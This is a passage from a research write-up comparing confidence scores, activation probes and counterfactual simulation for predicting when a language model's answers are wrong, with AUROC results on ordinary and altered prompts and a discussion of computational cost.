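| Confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe at the located variable | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The two probes differ only in where they read the activations, so comparing them shows what the causal analysis contributed. On the price task, they did equally well when prices were in dollars, so a test on ordinary prompts could not have shown which would do better on altered ones. Averaged over all five tasks, the AUROC on ordinary prompts was 0.88 for the probe at the last token and 0.90 for the probe at the located variable. Over the ten kinds of altered prompt, the averages were 0.71 and 0.78. The whole difference came from three tasks. In the other two, the probes scored almost the same, probably because the variable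 was located at the last token.

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt, but with 20 inserted runs and a five-token answer, it takes 100 passes through the model instead of 5. It also requires a known mechanism and pairs of prompts for locating the variables. It needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare. However, half the answers in the test sets were wrong, so a larger share of its alarms would be false in ordinary use, where errors are less common.

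The advantage shrinks when researchers know little about the mechanism. On MMLU, simulation scored 0.785 on ordinary prompts, below the 0.810 for confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of the task.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The heads that predicted the nesting rule while working against it are a counterexample, although they predicted which rule a model would follow, not whether a particular answer was right. Conversely, some representations in Llama's early layers strongly affected its answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.
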